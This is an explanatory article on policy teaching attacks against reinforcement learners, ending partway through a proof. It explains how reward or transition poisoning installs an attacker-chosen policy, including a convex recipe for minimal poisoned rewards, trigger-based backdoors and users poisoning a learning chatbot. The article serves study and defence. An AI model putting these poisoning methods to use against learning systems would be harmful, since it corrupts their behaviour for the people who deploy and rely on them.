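# Policy teaching attacks: steering reinforcement learners toward a target policy by changing rewards or environments

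## What is a policy teaching attack?

A policy teaching attack steers a reinforcement learning system, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, toward behaviour that an attacker chose in advance. The attacker makes small changes to the rewards the program receives during training, or to the way its environment responds, so that the chosen behaviour earns the most reward. The attacker doesn't alter the learning algorithm, which still searches for the behaviour with the highest reward.

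Such tampering is plausible because rewards often come from strangers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that recommendation systems commonly treat clicks, purchases or viewing time as reward, and that chatbots may use a user's mood or the length of the chat. Anyone who uses such a system can therefore change a small part of the data it learns from. The same mathematics describes a well-meaning teacher who adds incentives.

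### How a reinforcement learner decides

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the field as a class of methods for sequential decision tasks, in which an agent acts, the environment responds, and the agent uses the response to choose better next time. The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $R(s,a)$ that gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ that give the chance of then moving to state $s'$. Most versions add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later worth $\gamma$ times as much as the same reward now. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

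*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses an MDP small enough to solve by hand. It has two states, A and B. In either state, the agent can "stay" there for a reward of 1 or "move" to the other state for a reward of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to every state. This MDP has four: always stay, always move, and two that stay in one state and move in the other. The V-value of a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from a given state if it follows that policy forever:

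$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

Always staying is worth $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 1/(1-0.9) = 10$ from either state. Always moving is worth 0.

The Q-value asks a narrower question: what does the agent get if it takes action $a$ now and follows the policy from the next step on? For the best policy, the Q-values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation,

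$$Q^{*}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a) \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')$$

which splits the worth of an action into the payment now and the discounted worth of the best continuation. The best policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. In the two-state MDP the best continuation is worth 10 from either state, so

$$Q^{*}(\text{stay}) = 1 + 0.9 \times 10 = 10, \qquad Q^{*}(\text{move}) = 0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9.$$

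By moving once, the agent loses exactly one unit of reward on that step and nothing afterward, because it can earn just as much from the other state.

An agent that does not know $R$ and $P$ has to estimate these numbers from experience. Q-learning keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. After each step it shifts the entry for the action just taken part of the way toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

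$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state the agent lands in, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. If the table starts at zero and the learning rate is 0.5, choosing "stay" in A once raises its entry to 0.5, and choosing it again raises the entry to 0.975. With continued practice, the entry approaches 10. The agent typically keeps trying alternatives by following an ε-greedy rule, which takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. Because the update uses $r_t$ directly, anyone who changes the reward can change what the agent learns.

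Regret measures what an agent loses while it learns. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, write it as

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \rho^{*} T - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t$$

where $\rho^{*}$ is the average reward per step of the best policy. In the two-state MDP $\rho^{*}$ is 1, so an agent that tries "move" 50 times in its first 1,000 steps has a regret of 50. For tasks that come in episodes, *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) gives the matching definition: the sum, over episodes, of the gap between the best achievable V-value and the V-value of the policy the agent used. A no-regret learner is one whose average shortfall shrinks to zero as training goes on. Online attackers rely on this competence. Put a no-regret learner in a doctored environment and it will come to follow, on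 nearly every step, whichever policy is clearly best there.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker first chooses a target policy, $\pi^{\dagger}$. In Ma and colleagues' example, this is "always move", the worst of the four policies. The attacker then looks for the smallest change to the environment that makes the target policy uniquely best for the learner. Zhang and colleagues also allow a partial target, which constrains the agent's actions in only a few states.

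Requiring the target policy to be uniquely optimal causes a technical difficulty. Suppose the attacker subtracts 0.5 from every "stay" reward and adds 0.5 to every "move" reward. Both actions now give a reward of 0.5, all four policies have a value of 5, and the learner may settle on any of them. Changing each reward by slightly more than 0.5 makes always moving uniquely optimal, but a smaller excess over 0.5 would also work. There is no smallest successful change, so the attacker's minimization problem has no solution.

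Ma and colleagues repair this with a margin $\varepsilon > 0$. They require

$$Q(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) \ge Q(s,a) + \varepsilon \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every other action } a.$$

In the example, $\varepsilon = 1$, so the attacker must make "move" look better than "stay" by as much as "stay" is actually better than "move". The margin also allows for estimation error, because the learner still picks the target action if each of its Q-value estimates is off by less than half the margin. However, a wide margin requires a larger change than making the target action only slightly better.

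Rakhsha and colleagues measure the margin in a policy's overall score instead of in Q-values. With discounting, the score is $(1-\gamma)$ times the policy's expected discounted reward, which puts it on the scale of a reward per step. Suppose the agent starts in A or B with equal chance. Always staying scores 1. A policy that stays in A but moves in B is worth 10 from A and 9 from B, or 9.5 on average, so it scores 0.95. The one-unit gap in Q-values becomes a gap of 0.05 in score, so margins from papers that measure them differently can't be compared without this conversion.

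An agent that is still learning may never settle on a policy at all, so for that case Rakhsha and colleagues use the fraction of steps on which the agent's action differs from the target:

$$\text{AvgMiss}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \mathbb{1}\left[a_t \ne \pi^{\dagger}(s_t)\right]$$

The attacker wants this fraction close to zero.

### What the attacker changes, when, and with what knowledge

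Reward poisoning changes the learner's rewards, while transition poisoning changes the probability that an action leads to a given next state. An attacker may combine the two. Which of them an attacker can change depends on the application. Rakhsha and colleagues give the examples of inventory management, where market supply and demand control the transitions, and a conversational program whose state is the history of the conversation.

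An offline attack makes its changes once, before the agent computes its policy. Ma and colleagues study a victim that learns from a stored batch of records, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The attacker changes only the rewards. The offline attacker in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaces the true reward function with the closest one, in Euclidean distance, that makes the target policy uniquely optimal. An online attack happens while the agent learns, changing each reward $r_t$ to $r_t + \delta_t$ before the agent receives it. Zhang and colleagues consider the batch problem easier because the attacker has all the data at once. They call an online attack adaptive if $\delta_t$ depends on the learner's current internal state, such as its Q-table, and non-adaptive if it depends only on what has just happened in the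 environment.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the environment and the learner, while a black-box attacker must infer what it needs from observation. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey, also lists a grey-box category. The theory mostly assumes well-informed attackers. Zhang and colleagues' attacker sees the learner's entire Q-table at every step and doesn't know only the future randomness. Ma and colleagues' attacker has the original dataset and knows how the learner estimates its model from it. Rakhsha and colleagues assume less knowledge of the victim. Their attacker knows the true environment but not the agent's algorithm, and relies only on the agent learning well. This literature commonly assumes that the attacker knows the environment, but in practice the attacker might have to learn it first.

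### Measuring the cost

Attack cost is the size of the change, and a norm turns many separate changes into one number. The $\ell_1$ norm adds up their absolute sizes, the $\ell_2$ norm takes the square root of the sum of their squares, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm keeps only the largest. In the tie described above, the attacker altered four rewards by 0.5 each. That costs 2 in the $\ell_1$ norm, 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm and 0.5 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Rakhsha and colleagues fold rewards and transitions into one formula, where hats mark the poisoned environment and bars the original:

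$$\text{Cost} = \left(\sum_{s,a}\Big(C_r\,\big|\widehat{R}(s,a)-\overline{R}(s,a)\big| + C_p \sum_{s'}\big|\widehat{P}(s,a,s')-\overline{P}(s,a,s')\big|\Big)^{p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The weights $C_r$ and $C_p$ set the relative penalties on changing rewards and transitions, and $p$ selects the norm. A very large $C_p$ restricts the attacker to changing rewards, and a very large $C_r$ to changing transitions.

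Rakhsha and colleagues consider the largest single change the suitable measure for offline attacks and the total change over time the relevant one for online attacks. An offline attacker edits a fixed table once, and the learner can then plan with it indefinitely. The length of training therefore doesn't affect how much the attacker has to change, and the main risk to the attacker is that someone notices an entry that is far from its true value. An online attacker has to make a new change on every step at which it interferes, so its changes add up.

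In the two-state MDP, one online attacker adds 2 to every "move" reward. Moving forever is then worth 20 and staying once is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$, which meets the margin of 1. Another attacker subtracts 2 from every "stay" reward, so that moving forever is worth 0 and staying once is worth −1, which meets the same margin. The largest single change is 2 in both cases. But over a million steps in which the learner tries "stay" only 1,000 times, the first attacker changes rewards by a total of 1,998,000 and the second by 2,000. The second attack is a non-target-only attack, which leaves the rewards for the target policy's own actions unchanged, so its total stops growing once the learner stops taking other actions.

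Zhang and colleagues cap the size of each $\delta_t$ and define "attack cost" differently, as the number of steps on which the learner's Q-table still does not match the target. A small value means the attack is fast, but the total change to the rewards may still be large.

### Neighbouring techniques

A policy teaching attack changes the policy an agent learns, so the agent misbehaves even when its observations are accurate. Most early work on attacking reinforcement learners concerned test-time attacks, which distort what an agent with a fixed policy perceives. In an example from Ma and colleagues, altered pixels make an agent playing the video game Pong mistake one state for another, so it moves down when it would have moved up. Its policy never changes, so the bad behaviour stops when the distortion does.

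Backdoor attacks are more similar to policy teaching, because the attacker may plant a backdoor during training by the same means. They differ in when the planted behaviour appears. Wu and colleagues describe MARNet, an attack on teams of cooperating agents that combines manipulated rewards with poisoned actions and a specially designed trigger. The agents perform normally until the trigger appears in the environment, and then their performance collapses. A target policy in the sense of Ma and colleagues needs no trigger, because the learner estimates that it is the best policy available and always follows it.

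Reward shaping also changes rewards, but it speeds up learning while preserving the optimal policy. Ma and colleagues applied it to their two-state MDP, changing the rewards for "stay" and "move" to 0 and −1. The learner reached its final Q-values after one round of calculation, and "stay" remained better by exactly 1.

### A chatbot that learns from its users

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the threat with a hypothetical chatbot that learns from users' moods. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the chatbot's reply. When the chatbot greets a benign user with a compliment, the user thanks it, and the chatbot decodes the gratitude as a positive reward. An adversarial user answers the same compliment with anger, which the chatbot decodes as a negative reward. The attacker thus poisons the reward by typing, and enough feigned anger would teach the chatbot to stop giving the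 compliment.

Zhang and colleagues offer Tay as a real case. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline sixteen hours later, after it had begun to post racist and abusive messages. Citing Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016), Zhang and colleagues write that a group of users deliberately taught it these remarks. Tay did learn from the public, and some of the public had organized against it, but otherwise the case only loosely fits the idea of a policy teaching attack. Neff and Nagy say Tay stored past conversations and used them to rank possible answers. They describe no reward signal, and nobody in their account computed a target policy or tried to keep the interference small. They studied how people talked about Tay and did not set out to explain how or why it turned antisocial. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack" on a vulnerability in the program,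 but The Next Web (2016) reported that the company did not say what the vulnerability was. Neff and Nagy also relay a journalist's report that users had found a feature that made Tay repeat offensive statements, which it could have done without learning anything.

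## How can a well-meaning teacher steer an agent with incentives?

Computer scientists studied this kind of manipulation as a form of help before they studied it as an attack. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, describe parents who want their child to come straight home from school instead of stopping at the park. They can't control where he walks, but they can offer him more TV time or money for a snack. Teachers use gold stars and shops use discounts in much the same way. Economists had worked on such principal-agent problems, in which one party pays another to act on its behalf, since the 1970s. Zhang and Parkes studied the problem in a Markov decision process, where the agent makes a sequence of choices and an incentive in one state can change its actions in many others.

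### What the teacher may offer

In their model the agent receives a reward $R(s)$ for being in state $s$, whatever it does there. The interested party, as they call the teacher, has a reward function $G(s)$ of its own and may add an incentive $\Delta(s)$ to the agent's. The agent then follows the best policy for $R + \Delta$. An incentive is admissible for a target policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ if it meets three conditions:

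$$V_{\Delta}(s) = \Delta(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,\pi^{\dagger}(s))\, V_{\Delta}(s') \quad \text{for every } s$$

$$V_{\Delta}(\text{start}) \le D_{\max}, \qquad 0 \le \Delta(s) \le \Delta_{\max}$$

The first line defines the expected discounted total that the teacher pays an agent following the target policy. The second caps that total at $D_{\max}$, rules out punishments and limits the incentive in any one state. The teacher pays nothing for an offer in a state the agent never reaches.

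Incentives that depend only on the state cannot teach some policies. In the two-state MDP, they cannot teach the agent always to move. The agent loses one unit of reward each time it moves, so B would have to be worth clearly more than A for it to leave A, and A clearly more than B for it to return. A bonus on the action "move" avoids this problem. At 1 per move the agent is indifferent between moving and staying, and any larger bonus makes it prefer to move, so the teacher can succeed with bonuses whose discounted total is a little over 10.

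### One policy is easy, the best policy is hard

A teacher who already knows which policy to induce has a simple calculation to do. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, write it as a linear program, a minimization in which the objective and all the constraints are linear. Standard software solves such programs quickly. It works because the value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, $V = (I - \gamma P_{\pi^{\dagger}})^{-1}(R+\Delta)$, where $P_{\pi^{\dagger}}$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the target policy. The requirement that the target action beat every alternative $a$ by a margin $\varepsilon$ is then a list of linear inequalities:

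$$(P_{\pi^{\dagger}} - P_a)(I-\gamma P_{\pi^{\dagger}})^{-1}(R+\Delta) \ge \varepsilon$$

The left side is the expected value of the next state under the target action minus its expected value under $a$. The reward in the current state drops out because the agent gets it either way. Among the incentives that satisfy these inequalities, the program finds the one with the smallest expected payout.

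Parents usually don't have one exact route in mind, though. They want the best behaviour they can get within their budget, so the policy becomes an unknown, and each policy has its own inequalities. With 20 states and 5 actions there are $5^{20}$ policies, about 95 trillion.

Zhang and Parkes prove that this version is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in its size. They do so by turning any knapsack problem into a teaching problem. In the knapsack problem, there are $n$ items with weights $c_i$ and values $v_i$, and one must pick the most valuable set whose total weight is at most $C$. In the corresponding teaching problem, the agent goes through the items in order and takes or leaves each one. Taking item $i$ leads to a state where the agent's reward is $-c_i\gamma^{-i}$ and the teacher's is $v_i\gamma^{-i}$. The factor $\gamma^{-i}$ cancels the discounting,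 so taking the item lowers the agent's total discounted reward by $c_i$ and raises the teacher's by $v_i$. Without incentives, the agent takes nothing. An incentive of $c_i\gamma^{-i}$ is just enough to make it take item $i$, and uses $c_i$ of the budget. With a budget of $C$, the best incentives therefore make the agent take the items that solve the knapsack problem.

A teacher with a budget of 7 might choose among three items with weights 3, 4 and 5 and values 4, 5 and 7. The third item has the most value per unit of weight, but choosing it leaves 2 units, too little for either of the others, so the teacher ends up with a value of 7. The first two items together weigh exactly 7 and are worth 9. A teacher who picks items one at a time by value per unit of weight can therefore miss the best policy.

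Zhang and Parkes solve the problem exactly with a mixed integer program, a linear program with extra yes-or-no variables that record which action the agent takes in each state. On a 2.4 GHz Pentium IV, problems with 16 states took about 20 seconds and problems with 20 states took 4 to 7 minutes. The solving time appeared to grow exponentially with the number of states.

### When the teacher does not know what the agent wants

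All of this assumes that the teacher knows the agent's rewards, which parents rarely do. Watching the agent helps, but seeing a child go to the park doesn't show how much he likes it, and that determines how large an incentive would change his mind. Zhang and Parkes decided against asking the agent directly, because people find such questions hard to answer and a teacher who can't control the agent's actions can hardly make it answer.

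They propose active indirect elicitation instead. The teacher starts with every reward function that would explain the agent's present behaviour, guesses one of them, and offers an incentive that would induce the target policy if the guess were right. If the agent adopts the target policy, the teacher stops, whether or not the guess was correct. Otherwise, the guess was wrong. The true rewards plus the incentive must make the agent's new behaviour optimal, so the teacher discards every reward function for which this fails.

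Suppose that in the two-state MDP the teacher knows only that staying is worth between 0 and 4 per step to the agent, and that moving is worth nothing. The teacher guesses that staying is worth 2 and offers 2.5 per move. The agent keeps staying, so staying must be worth at least 2.5. The teacher then guesses 3.25, the midpoint of the remaining range, and offers 3.75. The agent now moves, although the teacher hasn't learned exactly what staying is worth.

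The margin guarantees that this process ends. Each failed offer rules out a small cube of reward functions around the guess as well as the guess itself, and only finitely many cubes fit into the space of possible rewards. A teacher who always guesses the centre of gravity of the remaining set does much better, since each failure then removes at least $1/e$ of its volume, about 37%. Zhang and Parkes show that this strategy needs at most

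$$|S| \log_b \frac{R_{\max}}{\delta}, \qquad b = \frac{1}{1-1/e}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{2\gamma}$$

rounds, where $|S|$ is the number of states and $R_{\max}$ the largest possible reward. With two states, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and a margin of 0.1, the bound is about 23 rounds, while the number of cubes is 32,400.

Computing the exact centre of gravity is intractable in general. Averaging a modest number of random points from the set preserves the logarithmic bound with high probability, but Zhang and Parkes doubted that even this would scale to large state spaces. They also tried a heuristic that picks a guess and an incentive as far as possible from the edge of every constraint. In a simulation where an advertiser wanted a publisher to arrange a website's links in a certain way, the heuristic took about 10 rounds on average for MDPs with up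 to 100 states.

When the teacher wants the best policy its budget can induce, a wrong guess about the agent's rewards may still predict the agent's behaviour correctly, and the teacher can miss a better policy. The algorithm therefore remembers the best result so far and considers only guesses under which it could improve on that result by at least $\kappa$. When no such guess remains, the best result found is within $\kappa$ of the best policy that the budget can induce with the required margin. Zhang and Parkes tested the algorithm on simulated children walking home, and their best heuristic averaged fewer than 7 rounds at every problem size. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) extended the fixed-target method to teachers who see only part of the agent's behaviour or care about only some of its choices.

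A shrewder child could defeat this procedure by holding out, because each refusal brings another offer. Both 2008 papers mostly assume that the agent responds to the current offer without thinking about later ones. *A General Approach to Environment Design with One Agent* (Zhang, Chen and Parkes, 2009) describes a case where this assumption is unnecessary. If the teacher cares only about whether the desired behaviour occurs, and the agent prefers any offer to none, then a sufficiently patient agent eventually complies so that the teacher keeps making offers.

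The same paper extends policy teaching into a general theory of environment design. The agent can be any decision-maker that chooses in a fixed, known way but has partly unknown preferences. The interested party may change the agent's surroundings within limits, by rearranging a website, placing obstacles in a robot's path or, in an MDP, changing where actions lead. The guess-and-observe method also applies here. If there are finitely many possibilities for the agent's preferences, the method takes at most as many rounds as there are possibilities, plus a term that grows logarithmically as $\kappa$ shrinks.

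### Rewards that change the speed of learning only

Some added rewards can never teach a new policy because they leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which rewards have this property, since engineers often add rewards only to help an agent learn. A careless addition can teach unwanted behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on that paper, quotes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding toward its goal and no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

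The safe additions give each state a potential $\Phi(s)$ and pay the agent for the change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding $F$ to the rewards lowers every Q-value in state $s$ by $\Phi(s)$. This doesn't change the ranking of actions in that state, so the best policy stays the same.

If state A in the two-state MDP has a potential of 0 and state B has a potential of 10, moving from A to B earns a bonus of 9. Moving back incurs a penalty of 10, which is worth 9 after one step of discounting, so the round trip gains nothing. The Q-values in A are still 10 for "stay" and 9 for "move". Ma and colleagues shaped the rewards in this MDP with a potential of 10 in both states, which is the true value of each state. The shaped values are therefore all zero, and the learner only has to learn the immediate rewards.

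Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward that is not potential-based can change the best policy in some MDP, unless one assumes more about the MDP. A reward designer who wants to keep the best policy unchanged should therefore add only potential-based rewards, but a policy teacher must use other kinds.

### When any allowed policy will do

Sometimes the teacher only wants to keep the agent away from certain actions. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a teacher who has a list of allowed actions for each state. The teacher looks for a small change to the rewards, in the $\ell_2$ norm, such that every near-optimal policy uses only allowed actions in the states it visits. The objective also includes the agent's score under the original rewards, weighted by $\lambda$, so that the agent still performs well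 on the original task.

Computing the best incentives is harder when the designer accepts any policy from a set than when there is a single target. A single target gives one set of constraints to satisfy, but an allowed set can contain exponentially many policies, and the designer has to find one that can be installed at low cost. Banihashem and colleagues show that it is NP-hard even to guarantee a cost within a factor close to the square root of the number of state-action pairs of the minimum. For 100 states and 4 actions, that square root is 20.

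The difficulty disappears if the agent's actions don't affect the next state, because the designer can then treat each state separately. In a state with one allowed action worth 0, two forbidden actions worth 3 and 1, and a required margin of 1, the optimal design raises the allowed action to 2, lowers the better forbidden action to 1 and leaves the other unchanged. The total change in rewards, measured by the Euclidean norm, is about 2.83. It would be 4 if the designer raised only the allowed action, and about 4.47 if the designer lowered only the forbidden ones.

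For the general case, a local search starts from the best allowed policy, tries ruling out one of that policy's actions at a time, and keeps a change if it lowers the total of two quantities, the size of the reward changes and the lost performance. In one of three small navigation tasks used as tests, the designer forbids the action leading to the most rewarding goal because someone might hijack it, which leaves two goals worth 10 and 5. The search steers the agent to the goal worth 5 because this takes smaller reward changes. The total is 3.82, against 14.96 for forcing the best allowed policy. On a cliff-edge task, the search found no improvement over that policy. The method works only for environments small enough to list in a table.

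### Paying an agent from a fixed budget

Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues (2024) return to the 2008 question in *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* and look for fast approximate answers. Their motivating example is a navigation app such as Waze, which may offer drivers coupons to explore quiet roads or pass an advertiser's shop. The principal (here the app) adds non-negative bonuses to state-action pairs, and the bonuses across all pairs must total at most a budget $B$. The agent maximizes its own reward plus the bonuses over a finite number of steps, and breaks ties in the principal's favour.

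This problem is also NP-hard, again because it includes the knapsack problem as a special case. Two almost identical bonus tables can give the principal very different results, so methods that improve a solution by small adjustments fail. Ben-Porat and colleagues found two kinds of MDP where approximation is still efficient.

One kind is a tree, in which each state has only one predecessor but chance may decide which branch the agent enters. The algorithm for trees uses the fact that if the principal gives the smallest bonus that induces a policy, the agent ends up exactly as well off as it was with no bonus. In the two-state MDP, for example, a bonus of 1 per move gives an always-moving agent a value of 10, the same value it got from staying. The bonus needed at one state therefore doesn't depend on the bonuses further down the tree, so the algorithm can work upward from the leaves. With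 a budget larger by a small fraction $\alpha$, it gives the principal at least as much value as the best solution under the original budget.

The other kind has deterministic transitions, and a budget of $B$ can induce a policy exactly when that policy gives the agent at most $B$ less reward than its best policy. In one example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, the agent's best path gives it 8 and the principal 2. A second path gives them 7 and 3.5, and the principal's best path gives them 6 and 5. A budget of 1 is enough to induce the second path, and a budget of 2 is enough to induce the third. The algorithm rounds rewards to multiples of a small step and keeps only the payoff combinations that no other combination beats for both sides. Ben-Porat and colleagues ran it on 10,000 random MDPs with five layers of ten states, and its results approached the true optimum as the rounding became finer.

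Since then, much of the work has treated incentives as contracts. In *Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs*, bonuses use up a budget but don't reduce the principal's own reward. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), the principal pays a non-negative transfer at every step, which is subtracted from its reward. In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the principal cannot see the agent's action and pays for outcomes. When either side's policy is fixed, the other faces an ordinary MDP and can use standard methods to solve it. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows the true transition probabilities. The principal knows them, but the contract has to work given the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applies a contract model with a capped payment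 to the rewards that steer language models.

### In what sense teaching and attacking are the same

Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Envy-free Policy Teaching to Multiple Agents*, call policy teaching and reward poisoning almost identical technically. Both require the target action to beat every alternative by a margin in the altered environment, and both minimize the size of the alteration. Banihashem and colleagues show that their own problem reduces to a reward poisoning attack when the allowed set contains a single policy and the weight on performance is zero. They note that the cost can represent either a teacher's spending or an attacker's wish to go unnoticed.

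The clearest formal difference between a well-meaning teacher and an attacker is whether penalties are allowed. Zhang and Parkes forbid them, as contract theory commonly does under the name of limited liability (*Single-dimensional Contract Design*, 2025). An attacker has no reason to accept this limit. Gan and colleagues show that a large enough penalty on every action outside the target policy always makes the agent adopt it. If rewards lie between $-h$ and $h$, a penalty of $2h/(1-\gamma)$ plus the margin is enough, because nothing the agent could earn later would make up for it. In the two-state MDP this formula gives 20 plus the margin, although a penalty of slightly more than 1 on "stay" would be enough.

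The choice between bonuses and penalties also affects whether the agent ends up better or worse off. A bonus of just over 1 per move leaves the agent with slightly more than the 10 it had before, whereas a penalty of just over 1 on "stay" leaves it with 0. Bonuses protect the agent in general, because it can keep its old policy and be no worse off. That makes them a reasonable stand-in for the agent's consent, which is otherwise missing from the equations.

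Bonuses alone can fail when a teacher has to be fair. Gan and colleagues consider a class in which each student gets a personal incentive scheme and no student should prefer a classmate's. Such schemes always exist if the teacher can use penalties, but may not exist if the teacher can use only bonuses. Their counterexample has two students with identical rewards but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. They note that someone designing a poisoning attack is less likely to worry about fairness.

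The equations don't specify whose interests count either. Zhang and Parkes's interested party maximizes its own value, and a shop offering discounts may not care about its customers' welfare. Banihashem and colleagues' teacher is closer to benevolent, because they score the agent on its original task. An attacker could also use only bonuses, which would raise the rewards that the learner records. But unlike the snack money, which a child can spend, a false reward is only a number in a program. Inflated "move" rewards in the two-state MDP raise the value that the learner calculates, but its owner receives nothing.

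## What is the smallest change to rewards that installs a chosen policy?

Zhang and Parkes's linear program finds the smallest bonuses that make an agent adopt a given policy. An attacker who can edit a learner's training data has more freedom, because they can lower rewards as well as raise them and nobody has to pay the false ones. Ma and colleagues worked out the smallest such change for a learner that plans from a stored dataset.

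### From two levels to one

The victim first estimates a model of the environment from the dataset's $T$ records. It estimates the transition probability $\hat P$ as the fraction of times an action taken in a state led to a given next state, and the reward $\hat R$ as the average recorded reward for each state-action pair. It then computes the best policy for this model, treating the estimates as exact.

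The attacker may replace the clean rewards $\mathbf{r}^0$ with any numbers $\mathbf{r}$. Since it changes nothing else, $\hat P$ stays the same, and the attacker can calculate it in advance. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\mathbf{r}} \ \|\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}^0\|_\alpha \quad \text{such that } \pi^{\dagger} \text{ is the only best policy for } (\hat P, \hat R)$$

where $\alpha$ selects the norm. This problem has two levels because the constraint contains an optimization of its own. For every candidate $\mathbf{r}$, the attacker would have to work out which policy the learner would choose.

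The trouble comes from the maximum over actions in the Bellman optimality equation. As the rewards change, a different action may attain the maximum, so the constraint isn't linear. But the attacker has already decided which action must be best in each state. Ma and colleagues therefore write the target action in place of the maximum and keep the margin $\varepsilon$ as a separate condition on the Q-values:

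$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P(\cdot|s,a)}\big[Q(s',\pi^{\dagger}(s'))\big]$$

The expectation averages over the next states $s'$, weighted by their estimated probabilities. The margin condition justifies the substitution because it ensures that the target action has the highest Q-value in every state, so $Q(s',\pi^{\dagger}(s'))$ is the maximum and the table $Q$ satisfies the original Bellman equation.

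The constraints are now linear in the unknowns $\mathbf{r}$, $\hat R$ and $Q$, and the objective is convex for any $\alpha \ge 1$. The problem is therefore convex, so every local minimum is global and standard software can find the smallest reward change that achieves the required margin.

### Why the program always has a solution

For fixed transition probabilities and a discount factor below 1, every reward table leads to exactly one table of optimal Q-values. The reverse also holds. One can write down any Q-values at all and solve the Bellman equation for the rewards that produce them:

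$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s'|s,a) \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

An attacker can therefore choose the Q-values it wants and then work out the rewards that produce them. Ma and colleagues set the Q-value to $\varepsilon$ for the target action in every state and to 0 for every other action, which meets the margin. The rewards that produce these Q-values are $(1-\gamma)\varepsilon$ for target actions and $-\gamma\varepsilon$ for the rest. This works in any MDP and for any target policy, including the worst one.

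In the two-state MDP with a margin of 1, this recipe sets every "move" reward to 0.1 and every "stay" reward to −0.9. Moving forever is then worth 1, and staying once before moving is worth $-0.9 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0$. The attack succeeds, but the Euclidean norm of the reward change is about 2.69, which is larger than necessary.

### The two-state example solved

Ma and colleagues' dataset for this MDP has four records, one for each pair of state and action. The target policy is to move from both states. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the poisoned rewards for moving out of A and B, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ the poisoned rewards for staying there. Always moving from A is worth $(m_A + 0.9\,m_B)/0.19$, and the program's two margin conditions reduce to

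$$0.526\,m_A + 0.474\,m_B - y_A \ge 1, \qquad 0.474\,m_A + 0.526\,m_B - y_B \ge 1.$$

Adding them gives $m_A + m_B - y_A - y_B \ge 2$. With the true rewards the left side is −2, so the attacker must raise it by 4. One large change has a larger Euclidean norm than several small ones with the same total, so the smallest change spreads the 4 evenly over the four rewards. Each "move" reward rises from 0 to 1 and each "stay" reward falls from 1 to 0, which gives a norm of $\sqrt{1+1+1+1} = 2$.

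In the poisoned data, always moving is worth 10 and staying once is worth 9, so the margin is exactly 1. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by running the learner on the poisoned data. The learner calculates a value of 10 for its own policy, as it did before the attack, but always moving earns nothing in the real environment.

The one-sided attacks from the discussion of cost, which add 2 to every "move" reward or subtract 2 from every "stay" reward, each have a Euclidean size of about 2.83. Measured by the sum of absolute changes, they and the even split all have size 4. The choice of norm therefore determines whether there is one smallest attack or many.

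### How much an attack has to cost

An attacker can estimate the cost before solving the program. Let $Q^0$ be the optimal Q-values in the clean data, and define

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) = \max_{s}\Big[\max_{a\ne\pi^{\dagger}(s)} Q^0(s,a) - Q^0(s,\pi^{\dagger}(s)) + \varepsilon\Big]_+$$

where $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers with 0. This is the largest amount by which the target action falls short of the required margin in any state. Ma and colleagues prove that the cost of the cheapest attack lies between two multiples of it:

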